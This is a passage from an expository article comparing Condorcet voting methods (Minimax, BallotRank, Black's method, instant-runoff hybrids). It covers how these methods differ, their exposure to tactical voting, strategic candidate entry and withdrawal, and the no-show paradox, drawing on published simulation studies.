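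Todd and Volić introduced a fourth method, BallotRank, which agrees with the others much less often. It adapts PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Candidates start with equal shares that add up to one. In each round, every candidate keeps a small part of their share and passes the rest to the candidates who beat them, in proportion to the size of each loss. The weight of the part a candidate keeps is their total winning margin divided by the sum of all candidates' total winning margins. The rounds continue until the shares settle, and the candidate with the largest share wins.

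A Condorcet winner keeps everything it receives and ends up with the whole unit, so BallotRank in this form is a Condorcet method. Todd and Volić also use a damped version, which divides 15 percent of the total equally among all candidates in each round. That version is not guaranteed to elect the Condorcet winner, but it did so in all 18,345 recorded elections and polls that had one.

For a cycle of three candidates at the top, we can work out the undamped result. The amount leaving each candidate must be the same once the shares have settled. If a candidate lost by L votes and the part they keep has weight k, they pass on a fraction L/(L + k) of their share. Their share must therefore be proportional to

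(L + k)/L = 1 + k/L

The winner is the candidate with the highest ratio of total winning margin to the margin of their one loss. In Oakland, this ratio is 6.5 for Hutchinson (299/46), 1.9 for Resnick (557/299) and 0.08 for Manigo (46/557), so BallotRank elects Hutchinson, as Minimax does.

BallotRank differs from Minimax when a slightly larger loss comes with a much larger win. Suppose A beats B by 10, B beats C by 12 and C beats A by 100. B has the smallest loss and wins under Minimax. C's ratio is 100/12 and B's is only 12/10, so BallotRank elects C. (So does Black's method.)

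Todd and Volić report that BallotRank matches the other three methods in only 6 of the 16 elections, and they consider this an advantage because BallotRank uses more of the ballot information. However, part of the disagreement seems to have another cause. The table divides the elections into four groups.

| BallotRank compared with the other three | Elections |
|---|---|
| Same winner | Oakland 2022; Dumfries and Galloway 2012 (ward 12) and 2022 (ward 3); Scottish Borders 2012; Renfrewshire 2012; West Dunbartonshire 2022 |
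| Different winner, but BallotRank elects the candidate with the smallest losing margin | Minneapolis 2021; Glasgow Govan 2007; Aberdeenshire 2022 |
| Different winner, no margins published | Argyll and Bute 2022; Angus 2012 and 2022; Fife 2012; North Lanarkshire 2017 |
| Minimax tie | Glasgow 2017; North Ayrshire 2012 |

In the second group, Minimax elects the same candidate as undamped BallotRank if it measures defeats by margins. BallotRank elects Arab in Minneapolis and Dornan in Govan, while Todd and Volić list Worlobah and Flanagan, who win when defeats are measured by winning votes.

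The Aberdeenshire case fits the same pattern. The three candidates in the cycle were Grant, who lost by 9 votes, Smith, who lost by 14, and Payne, who lost by 70. Todd and Volić list Payne as the winner under Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze. Minimax cannot elect Payne by margins, since Grant's loss is much smaller. The software almost certainly measured defeats by winning votes in all three methods, while BallotRank used margins. (With the usual damping, BallotRank elects Smith, because Smith did best against the five candidates outside the cycle.)

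BallotRank therefore agrees with Minimax by margins in at least 4 of the 14 elections without a Minimax tie (Oakland, Minneapolis, Govan and Aberdeenshire). Todd and Volić give no margins for the other ten, so the count could be higher. The list does not support the conclusion that BallotRank's extra information explains all the differences.

### Margins against winning votes

These cases suggest that how a method measures defeats can matter more than the choice of method. Ding and colleagues counted how often Minimax with margins and Minimax with winning votes elect different candidates. They give the rate among elections without a Condorcet winner. Multiplying that rate by the share of elections without a Condorcet winner gives the rate among all elections.

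| Collection | Elections | No Condorcet winner | Versions differ, given no Condorcet winner | Versions differ, all elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting polls | 974 | 205 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Condorcet Internet Voting Service polls | 22,477 | 6,050 | 9% | 2.4% |
| PrefLib political elections | 364 | 1 | 100% | 0.3% |
| American elections | 458 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% |

Together, the two political collections have only three elections without a Condorcet winner, so their percentages mean little on their own, but the two versions elected different candidates in two of the three. In the 14 elections on Todd and Volić's list that had no Minimax tie, switching between Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze never changed the winner. Switching from winning votes to margins changed it in Minneapolis and Govan, and also in Aberdeenshire if the software used winning votes there.

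Ties partly explain the lower rates in the polls. If no candidate beats every rival but some are unbeaten, both versions of Minimax elect exactly the unbeaten candidates, because they have no defeats. The versions can differ only when every candidate has a defeat. Many small polls lack a Condorcet winner only because of a tie at the top, so the two versions must differ in more than 9 percent of the internet polls in which every candidate has a defeat.

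### Letting Minimax stand for every Condorcet method

Researchers who compare Condorcet voting with instant runoff often simulate one Condorcet method and apply the result to all Condorcet methods. McCune and colleagues use Minimax and label it "Condorcet" in their tables. They argue that the choice of method does not affect their results because more than 99 percent of their simulated elections have a Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson make the same argument about their three-candidate elections and call the choice "largely immaterial".

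The inference is sound for averages over many elections. McCune and colleagues measure how far the winner is from the median voter on a line of length 1. In four-candidate elections with Alaska's polarised electorate and ideal voters, the average distance was 0.132 under instant runoff and 0.097 under Minimax.

Suppose 6 percent of the elections behind such an average had no Condorcet winner, about the most that one of their six models could have overall. Suppose also that Ranked Pairs and Minimax elected different candidates in 18 percent of those elections, as in Schulze's four-candidate cycles, and that each difference changed the winner's distance from the median by half the length of the line. The average would change by 0.06 × 0.18 × 0.5, or about 0.005, which is a seventh of the gap even with every assumption chosen to make the change large.

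The same calculation is less reassuring for Condorcet methods that work on different principles from Minimax, such as Black's method and the instant-runoff hybrids, which can differ from it even in a three-candidate cycle. If one of them differed from Minimax in every election without a Condorcet winner, the average could change by 0.03, nearly the whole gap. An effect that large is very unlikely, but the 99 percent rate of Condorcet winners does not rule it out, because that rate is an average over models with very different cycle rates.

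The inference is weakest for rare events. McCune and Wilson ask how often each method elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score. A Condorcet winner never has the lowest score on complete ballots, so a Condorcet method can elect such a candidate only when there is no Condorcet winner. The 99 percent figure excludes those elections.

Here the choice of method matters a great deal. In a three-candidate cycle, the Minimax winner's victory is larger than their loss, so their margins add up to a positive number and they cannot have the lowest Borda score. The hybrids have no such protection. Suppose 56 voters cast these ballots:

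| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | BCA |
| 15 | CAB |
| 8 | ABC |
| 8 | ACB |

A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 24. Minimax elects B, who loses by the smallest margin. Black's method elects C, whose margins add up to +14, compared with +4 for B and −18 for A. The hybrids eliminate C, who has the fewest first places (15, compared with 16 for A and 25 for B). They then elect A, who beats B but has the lowest Borda score and lost to C by 40 to 16.

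In a simulation that uses Minimax, the candidate with the lowest Borda score never wins on complete ballots without ties. This result does not hold for every Condorcet method. Some elect that candidate in fewer than 1 percent of such elections, and others never do.

The 99 percent figure also comes from elections with three or four candidates and thousands of voters, and may not hold for others. In a poll with ten voters and a dozen options, a quarter or more of elections may have no Condorcet winner, and the Smith set can be large enough that Ranked Pairs and Minimax often elect different candidates. Minimax still approximates the Schulze method well in such polls, since the two agreed in more than 90 percent of Schulze's trials at every size. A researcher studying Ranked Pairs, Black's method or the hybrids would have to run the method itself on the same ballots.

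## Tactical ballots, added candidates and abstention

Most of the simulations described so far assume that voters rank the candidates sincerely. If some voters misreport their preferences, they can create a cycle in an election that has a Condorcet winner, and Condorcet methods that agreed on the sincere ballots may then elect different candidates. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Sincere ranking |
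|---|---|
| 46 | ABC |
| 44 | BAC |
| 10 | CBA |

B beats A by 8 votes and beats C by 80, so B is the Condorcet winner. Suppose A's 46 supporters all vote ACB, although they like C least. A still beats C by 80 and loses to B by 8, but C now beats B by 12. The majorities form a cycle in which A has the smallest loss, so Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all elect A. Black's method also elects A. The instant-runoff hybrids eliminate C, who has only 10 first places, and then elect B, who still beats A by 54 to 46.

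In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) calls it burying when voters lower the likely winner on their ballots to help someone they prefer. The opposite tactic, compromising, means raising an acceptable candidate to stop a worse one, as supporters of small parties often do under plurality. Compromising cannot defeat a Condorcet winner under a Condorcet method. If B is the Condorcet winner, voters who prefer A to B already rank A above B, so moving A up changes none of B's contests. They can stop B only by making B lose to someone else.

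Tactical voting is easier when the sincere preferences already contain a cycle at the top. Some other candidate then beats the winner head-to-head, and the majority who prefer that candidate can create a Condorcet winner by all ranking that candidate first. Every Condorcet method is therefore open to tactical voting in every election with such a cycle.

### How often a tactic could work

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) compared 54 voting rules in three-candidate elections. They called an election manipulable if the voters who prefer some other candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else voted sincerely. They also measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total utility when all ballots were sincere. A candidate's total utility is the sum of how much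 each voter likes that candidate.

They generated voters in six ways. Two used surveys in which Germans and Americans rated politicians. The other four were impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models with one issue and with eight. The German surveys supplied 126,637 elections, one for each set of three politicians in each survey. The table gives the results for these elections in percent. (Nanson's method repeatedly eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is average or lower.)

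| Method | Manipulable | Elects the highest-utility candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff hybrids | 2.0 | 95.16 |
| Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Kemeny | 15.4 | 95.19 |
| Nanson | 15.4 | 95.19 |
| Baldwin | 15.6 | 95.17 |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise most first places | 20.0 | 95.15 |
| Black | 23.1 | 95.24 |
| Instant runoff (not a Condorcet method) | 2.0 | 94.45 |
| Borda (not a Condorcet method) | 37.7 | 95.42 |
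| Plurality (not a Condorcet method) | 22.5 | 90.27 |

The Condorcet methods in the table differ in utility by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because they nearly always elect the same candidate when voters are sincere. But Black's method is manipulable almost twelve times as often as the hybrids.

Few of these opportunities come from sincere cycles, which Song found in only 0.11 percent of triples from a larger set of the same surveys. So in roughly 15 percent of the elections, some group could have defeated the Condorcet winner under Minimax by creating a cycle. If voters took every such opportunity, cycles would be more than a hundred times as common as in sincere preferences. The choice of Condorcet method could therefore matter often in practice, even though cycles are rare in simulations with sincere ballots.

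The two surveys, the eight-issue model and impartial anonymous culture gave similar results for manipulability, and instant runoff and the hybrids were the most resistant. Under impartial culture with 99 voters, nearly every method was almost always manipulable, because the contests are so close that a small change can reverse them.

Green-Armytage's own study covers up to six candidates and includes Minimax but not the hybrids. Instant runoff can partly stand in for the hybrids, because Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that all of these methods are manipulable in the same three-candidate elections. They also prove that, with any number of candidates, a method that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise is manipulable only in elections where instant runoff is too. The table shows the percentage of manipulable elections.

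| Source of voters | Candidates | Minimax | Instant runoff | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial model, one issue | 3 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 28.2 |
| Spatial model, one issue | 6 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 84.9 |
| Spatial model, four issues | 3 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Spatial model, four issues | 6 | 48.6 | 18.5 | 73.6 |
| American surveys | 3 | 28.0 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| American surveys | 6 | 56.8 | 22.1 | 69.6 |

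The simulated electorates had 99 voters, and Minimax was no safer in larger ones. With four issues and three candidates, it was manipulable in 13.5 percent of elections with 9 voters, 18.6 percent with 159 and 19.7 percent with 2,559. Sincere cycles become rarer as electorates grow because they depend on chance, but burying depends on how preferences are divided.

With three candidates, we can write down exactly when it works. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner and everyone who prefers A to B votes ACB. Ties aside, Minimax then elects A if two conditions hold:

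- More voters rank the candidates CBA than the number of votes by which B beats A.
- A beats C by more than B beats A.

In the example, 10 voters rank CBA and B beats A by 8, while A beats C by 80. Multiplying every group of voters by a million would change neither comparison.

### Why the hybrids resist burying

Under a hybrid with three candidates, burying B can elect A only if it creates a cycle and B has the fewest first places. Otherwise B survives to the last round, where A still loses to B. Voters who put B first have no reason to help A, so burying B cannot elect A if B has more than a third of the first places. Green-Armytage proves this for instant runoff, and the same argument covers the hybrids.

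The protection fails when the Condorcet winner is a centrist whom few voters put first. Suppose the sincere ballots are 36 ABC, 20 BAC, 8 BCA and 36 CBA. B beats each rival 64 to 36 but has only 28 first places. If A's 36 supporters vote ACB instead, C beats B by 44 votes, B beats A by 28 and A beats C by 12. The tactic works under the hybrids, which eliminate B and elect A. It backfires under Minimax, which elects C, the candidate A's supporters like least, because C has the smallest loss.

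When candidates differ only on a left–right line, a centrist between two strong rivals often gets few first-choice votes. This helps explain why Minimax and instant runoff are about equally manipulable in the one-issue model, while Minimax is far more manipulable than instant runoff in the four-issue model. The case for the hybrids therefore depends on how often real elections have a popular compromise candidate with little first-choice support.

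### Information, coordination and defence

An election is manipulable if a tactic could succeed when the right voters knew what to do and everyone else stayed passive. In the 100-voter example, A's supporters must know that B would win, that B's lead over A is small, and that C is weak against A. Almost all of them must also use the tactic. If 40 or fewer of the 46 bury B, there is no cycle. If 41, 42 or 43 do, there is a cycle, but B has the smallest loss and still wins under Minimax. If 44 do, A and B tie, so A is sure to win only if at least 45 do.

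Green-Armytage tested a simple plan in which voters rank the candidate they want to elect first and the sincere winner last. Among elections that were manipulable under Minimax, it worked in 92 percent of those from the spatial model and 98 percent of those from impartial culture and the American surveys. A party could print these instructions on a leaflet, but choosing the right candidate to bury and persuading enough supporters to do it would be harder.

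C's supporters can respond, since they prefer B to A. If three of the ten vote BCA instead of CBA, C's margin over B falls from 12 to 6, so B has the smallest loss and wins under Minimax. C's supporters give up little by doing this, because C cannot win unless other voters bury both rivals. More generally, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to any given rival, and if that whole majority ranks the Condorcet winner first, no tactic by the remaining voters can succeed.

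B's supporters could instead retaliate by voting BCA. If all 44 do so, C beats A by 54 to 46 and B by 56 to 44. C is then the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast and wins under every Condorcet method, though 90 of the 100 voters like C least. Under Minimax, 37 retaliating voters are enough to elect C. This threat might deter A's supporters from burying B, but carrying it out would also hurt B's supporters.

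How easily voters can deter burying depends on how the method measures defeats. Suppose B's 44 supporters list only B. If A's supporters bury B anyway, A's loss has 54 winning votes, B's has 56 and C's has 46, so Minimax with winning votes elects C and the tactic backfires. With margins, A still wins, because the losses are 8 for A, 12 for B and 36 for C. Here B's supporters can protect B with a short ballot under winning votes, but under margins they would have to rank C above A.

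Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out how many voters a tactic needs, how likely it is to backfire and how easily others can block it. They chose it because it is simple and common in the literature. They also distinguish how often manipulation is possible from how often it happens, though they think it reasonable to expect that, other things being equal, more opportunities lead to more manipulation. There is little experience to test this against, because plurality, runoffs and instant runoff give voters no reason to bury anyone. The 2 and 15 percent in the German surveys are best read as a comparison of how exposed the methods are, since voters might actually manipulate a far smaller share of elections.

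### Entering and leaving the race

Candidates can act tactically too. A losing candidate may withdraw, or one with no chance of winning may enter, so that someone they prefer wins. Green-Armytage simulated both with 99 sincere voters and four issues, and assumed that candidates, like voters, prefer rivals who are closer to them. The table shows the percentage of elections in which at least one candidate had such an incentive. In the rows about entering, two candidates were already running.

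| Situation | Minimax | Borda | Instant runoff | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving, 3 running | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Leaving, 9 running | 0.8 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 43.4 |
| Leaving, 35 running | 2.2 | 2.6 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Entering, 1 potential entrant | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Entering, 9 potential entrants | 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Entering, 35 potential entrants | 1.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

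All Condorcet methods share minimax's low rates, because these incentives exist only when there is no Condorcet winner. If a losing candidate withdraws, a Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains. Likewise, if the final ballot has a Condorcet winner who was already running, that candidate also won before the new candidate entered. These incentives should therefore become rarer as the electorate grows, at least where sincere cycles also become rarer.

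Plassmann and Tideman's 2014 simulations of three-candidate elections confirm that, when ties are impossible, the choice of Condorcet method does not affect whether removing a loser can change the winner. With an odd number of voters, all seven Condorcet methods they tested allowed such a change in every election without a Condorcet winner and in no others.

All these figures assume sincere ballots. An added candidate can also matter by making it possible to bury a rival. In the 100-voter example, A's supporters can do nothing if C is not running, because B beats A by 54 to 46 in a two-way race. If C runs, they can create the cycle that elects A by burying B. A's party would therefore have a reason to encourage C to run, and C would have a reason to withdraw if C, like the ten CBA voters, prefers B to A.

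### Staying home

Moulin proved that under every Condorcet method, a voter can sometimes get a better result by abstaining. In *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019) measured how often a single voter can do this under six Condorcet methods and five models of voters. They simulated a million elections for each combination of method, model and size. For some cases with three or four candidates, they also counted the affected elections exactly under impartial anonymous culture, and the simulated results matched the exact ones almost perfectly.

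The table gives the highest percentage Brandt and colleagues found for any number of voters. The spatial model has two issue dimensions. The method in the second row, which they call Tideman's rule, elects the candidate whose defeats add up to the smallest total. It is a different method from Ranked Pairs.

| Method | 4 candidates, impartial culture | 4 candidates, spatial | 30 candidates, impartial culture | 30 candidates, spatial |
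|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1.0 | 0.1 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Smallest total of defeats | 0.8 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 2.4 |
| Black | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Nanson | 3.6 | 0.4 | 34.9 | 2.4 |
| Baldwin | 3.9 | 0.4 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| Copeland | 7.0 | 0.9 | 31.2 | 4.3 |

With 30 candidates, Black's method rewards abstention less often than the other methods compared under impartial culture, but more often than they do in the spatial model. Under impartial culture, voters rank the candidates at random and there is often no Condorcet winner, so Black's method usually elects the Borda winner, and the Borda count never rewards abstention. In the spatial model, Condorcet winners are common, and one voter can sometimes, by abstaining, make the method switch between electing the Condorcet winner and electing the Borda winner.

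Under Black's method, a voter can sometimes get their favourite elected by abstaining. Suppose four of nine voters rank ABC, three BCA, one BAC and one CAB. A beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and wins. If the BAC voter stays home, A and C tie at 4 to 4, so there is no Condorcet winner. Black's method then uses Borda scores and elects B, the absent voter's favourite, with 10 points to A's 9 and C's 5. Minimax still elects A, who has no defeats.

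Under Minimax, a single voter can gain by abstaining only if there is a cycle or a tie at the top. If there is a Condorcet winner, one voter's absence can at most turn that candidate's narrowest victories into ties, and only against candidates the voter likes less. Any candidate the voter prefers still loses to the Condorcet winner and so cannot win.

The peaks occurred in electorates of 3 to 99 voters. Under impartial anonymous culture, the rate must fall at least as fast as 1/n as the number of voters n grows, because one ballot can change the winner only if some comparison is nearly tied. Brandt and colleagues also checked 315 sets of complete ballots from PrefLib. One voter could have gained by abstaining in two of the 315 under Black's method, in one each under Copeland, Nanson and Baldwin, and in none under Minimax. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the results are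 consistent with the low rates from the spatial model.

### Where the methods differ most

Groups of voters have more opportunities to vote tactically than individuals do. Plassmann and Tideman tested 14 voting rules, seven of them Condorcet methods, for ties and a range of voting paradoxes, and they let whole groups act together in electorates of up to 101 voters. In the table, truncating means listing only a first choice. This is a milder form of burying, because a voter who lists only A no longer supports B against C, while one who buries B supports C over B. The figures are percentages of three-candidate elections. The Minimax column comes from Kemeny's method, which elects the same candidate as Minimax when there are three candidates.

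| Event | Voters | Minimax | Black | Instant-runoff hybrids | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie for first place | 11 | 2.27 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 2.79 |
| Tie for first place | 101 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| A group gains by truncating | 11 | 3.08 | 6.49 | 1.48 | 2.26 |
| A group gains by truncating | 101 | 3.71 | 5.67 | 0.53 | 3.00 |
| A group gains by abstaining | 11 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.48 | 0.94 |
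| A group gains by abstaining | 101 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Black's method is the most vulnerable to truncation and the hybrids are the least, the same order as for manipulation in general. The hybrids do worst on abstention with 11 voters, where Minimax has no cases. The truncation rate for Minimax was no lower with 101 voters than with 11, as we would expect if it depends, like burying, on how preferences are divided.

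The results are different if only one voter at a time can act. Plassmann and Tideman counted the elections with at least one tie or paradox, excluding failures of reinforcement. With 11 voters, the rate was 6.00 percent for Black's method, 3.79 percent for the hybrids and 2.79 percent for the other Condorcet methods. With 101 voters, the rates were 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48 percent, and with 1,001 they were all 0.12 percent. By this measure, the choice among Condorcet methods matters only in small electorates.

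With an even number of voters, part of the order reverses because ties are so common. With ten voters, Black's method tied in 6.5 percent of elections, compared with 15.1 percent for Copeland, 20.8 percent for Minimax and 21.3 percent for the hybrids. Plassmann and Tideman prefer Black's method partly because it ties less often. They argue that everyone notices a tie, while few voters could predict the other ballots well enough to risk voting tactically.

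Tideman also co-wrote the comparison of 54 rules, which favours the hybrids because they resist tactics. The two recommendations address different problems. A few members of a ten-person committee who know one another's views can coordinate their votes far more easily than a city's voters can. With ten voters, a group could gain by truncating in 14.5 percent of elections under Black's method and in 1.3 percent under the hybrids. A committee that trusts its members to vote sincerely has reason to choose Black's method, which avoids most ties. One that expects factions to coordinate would be safer with a hybrid and an agreed way of breaking ties.
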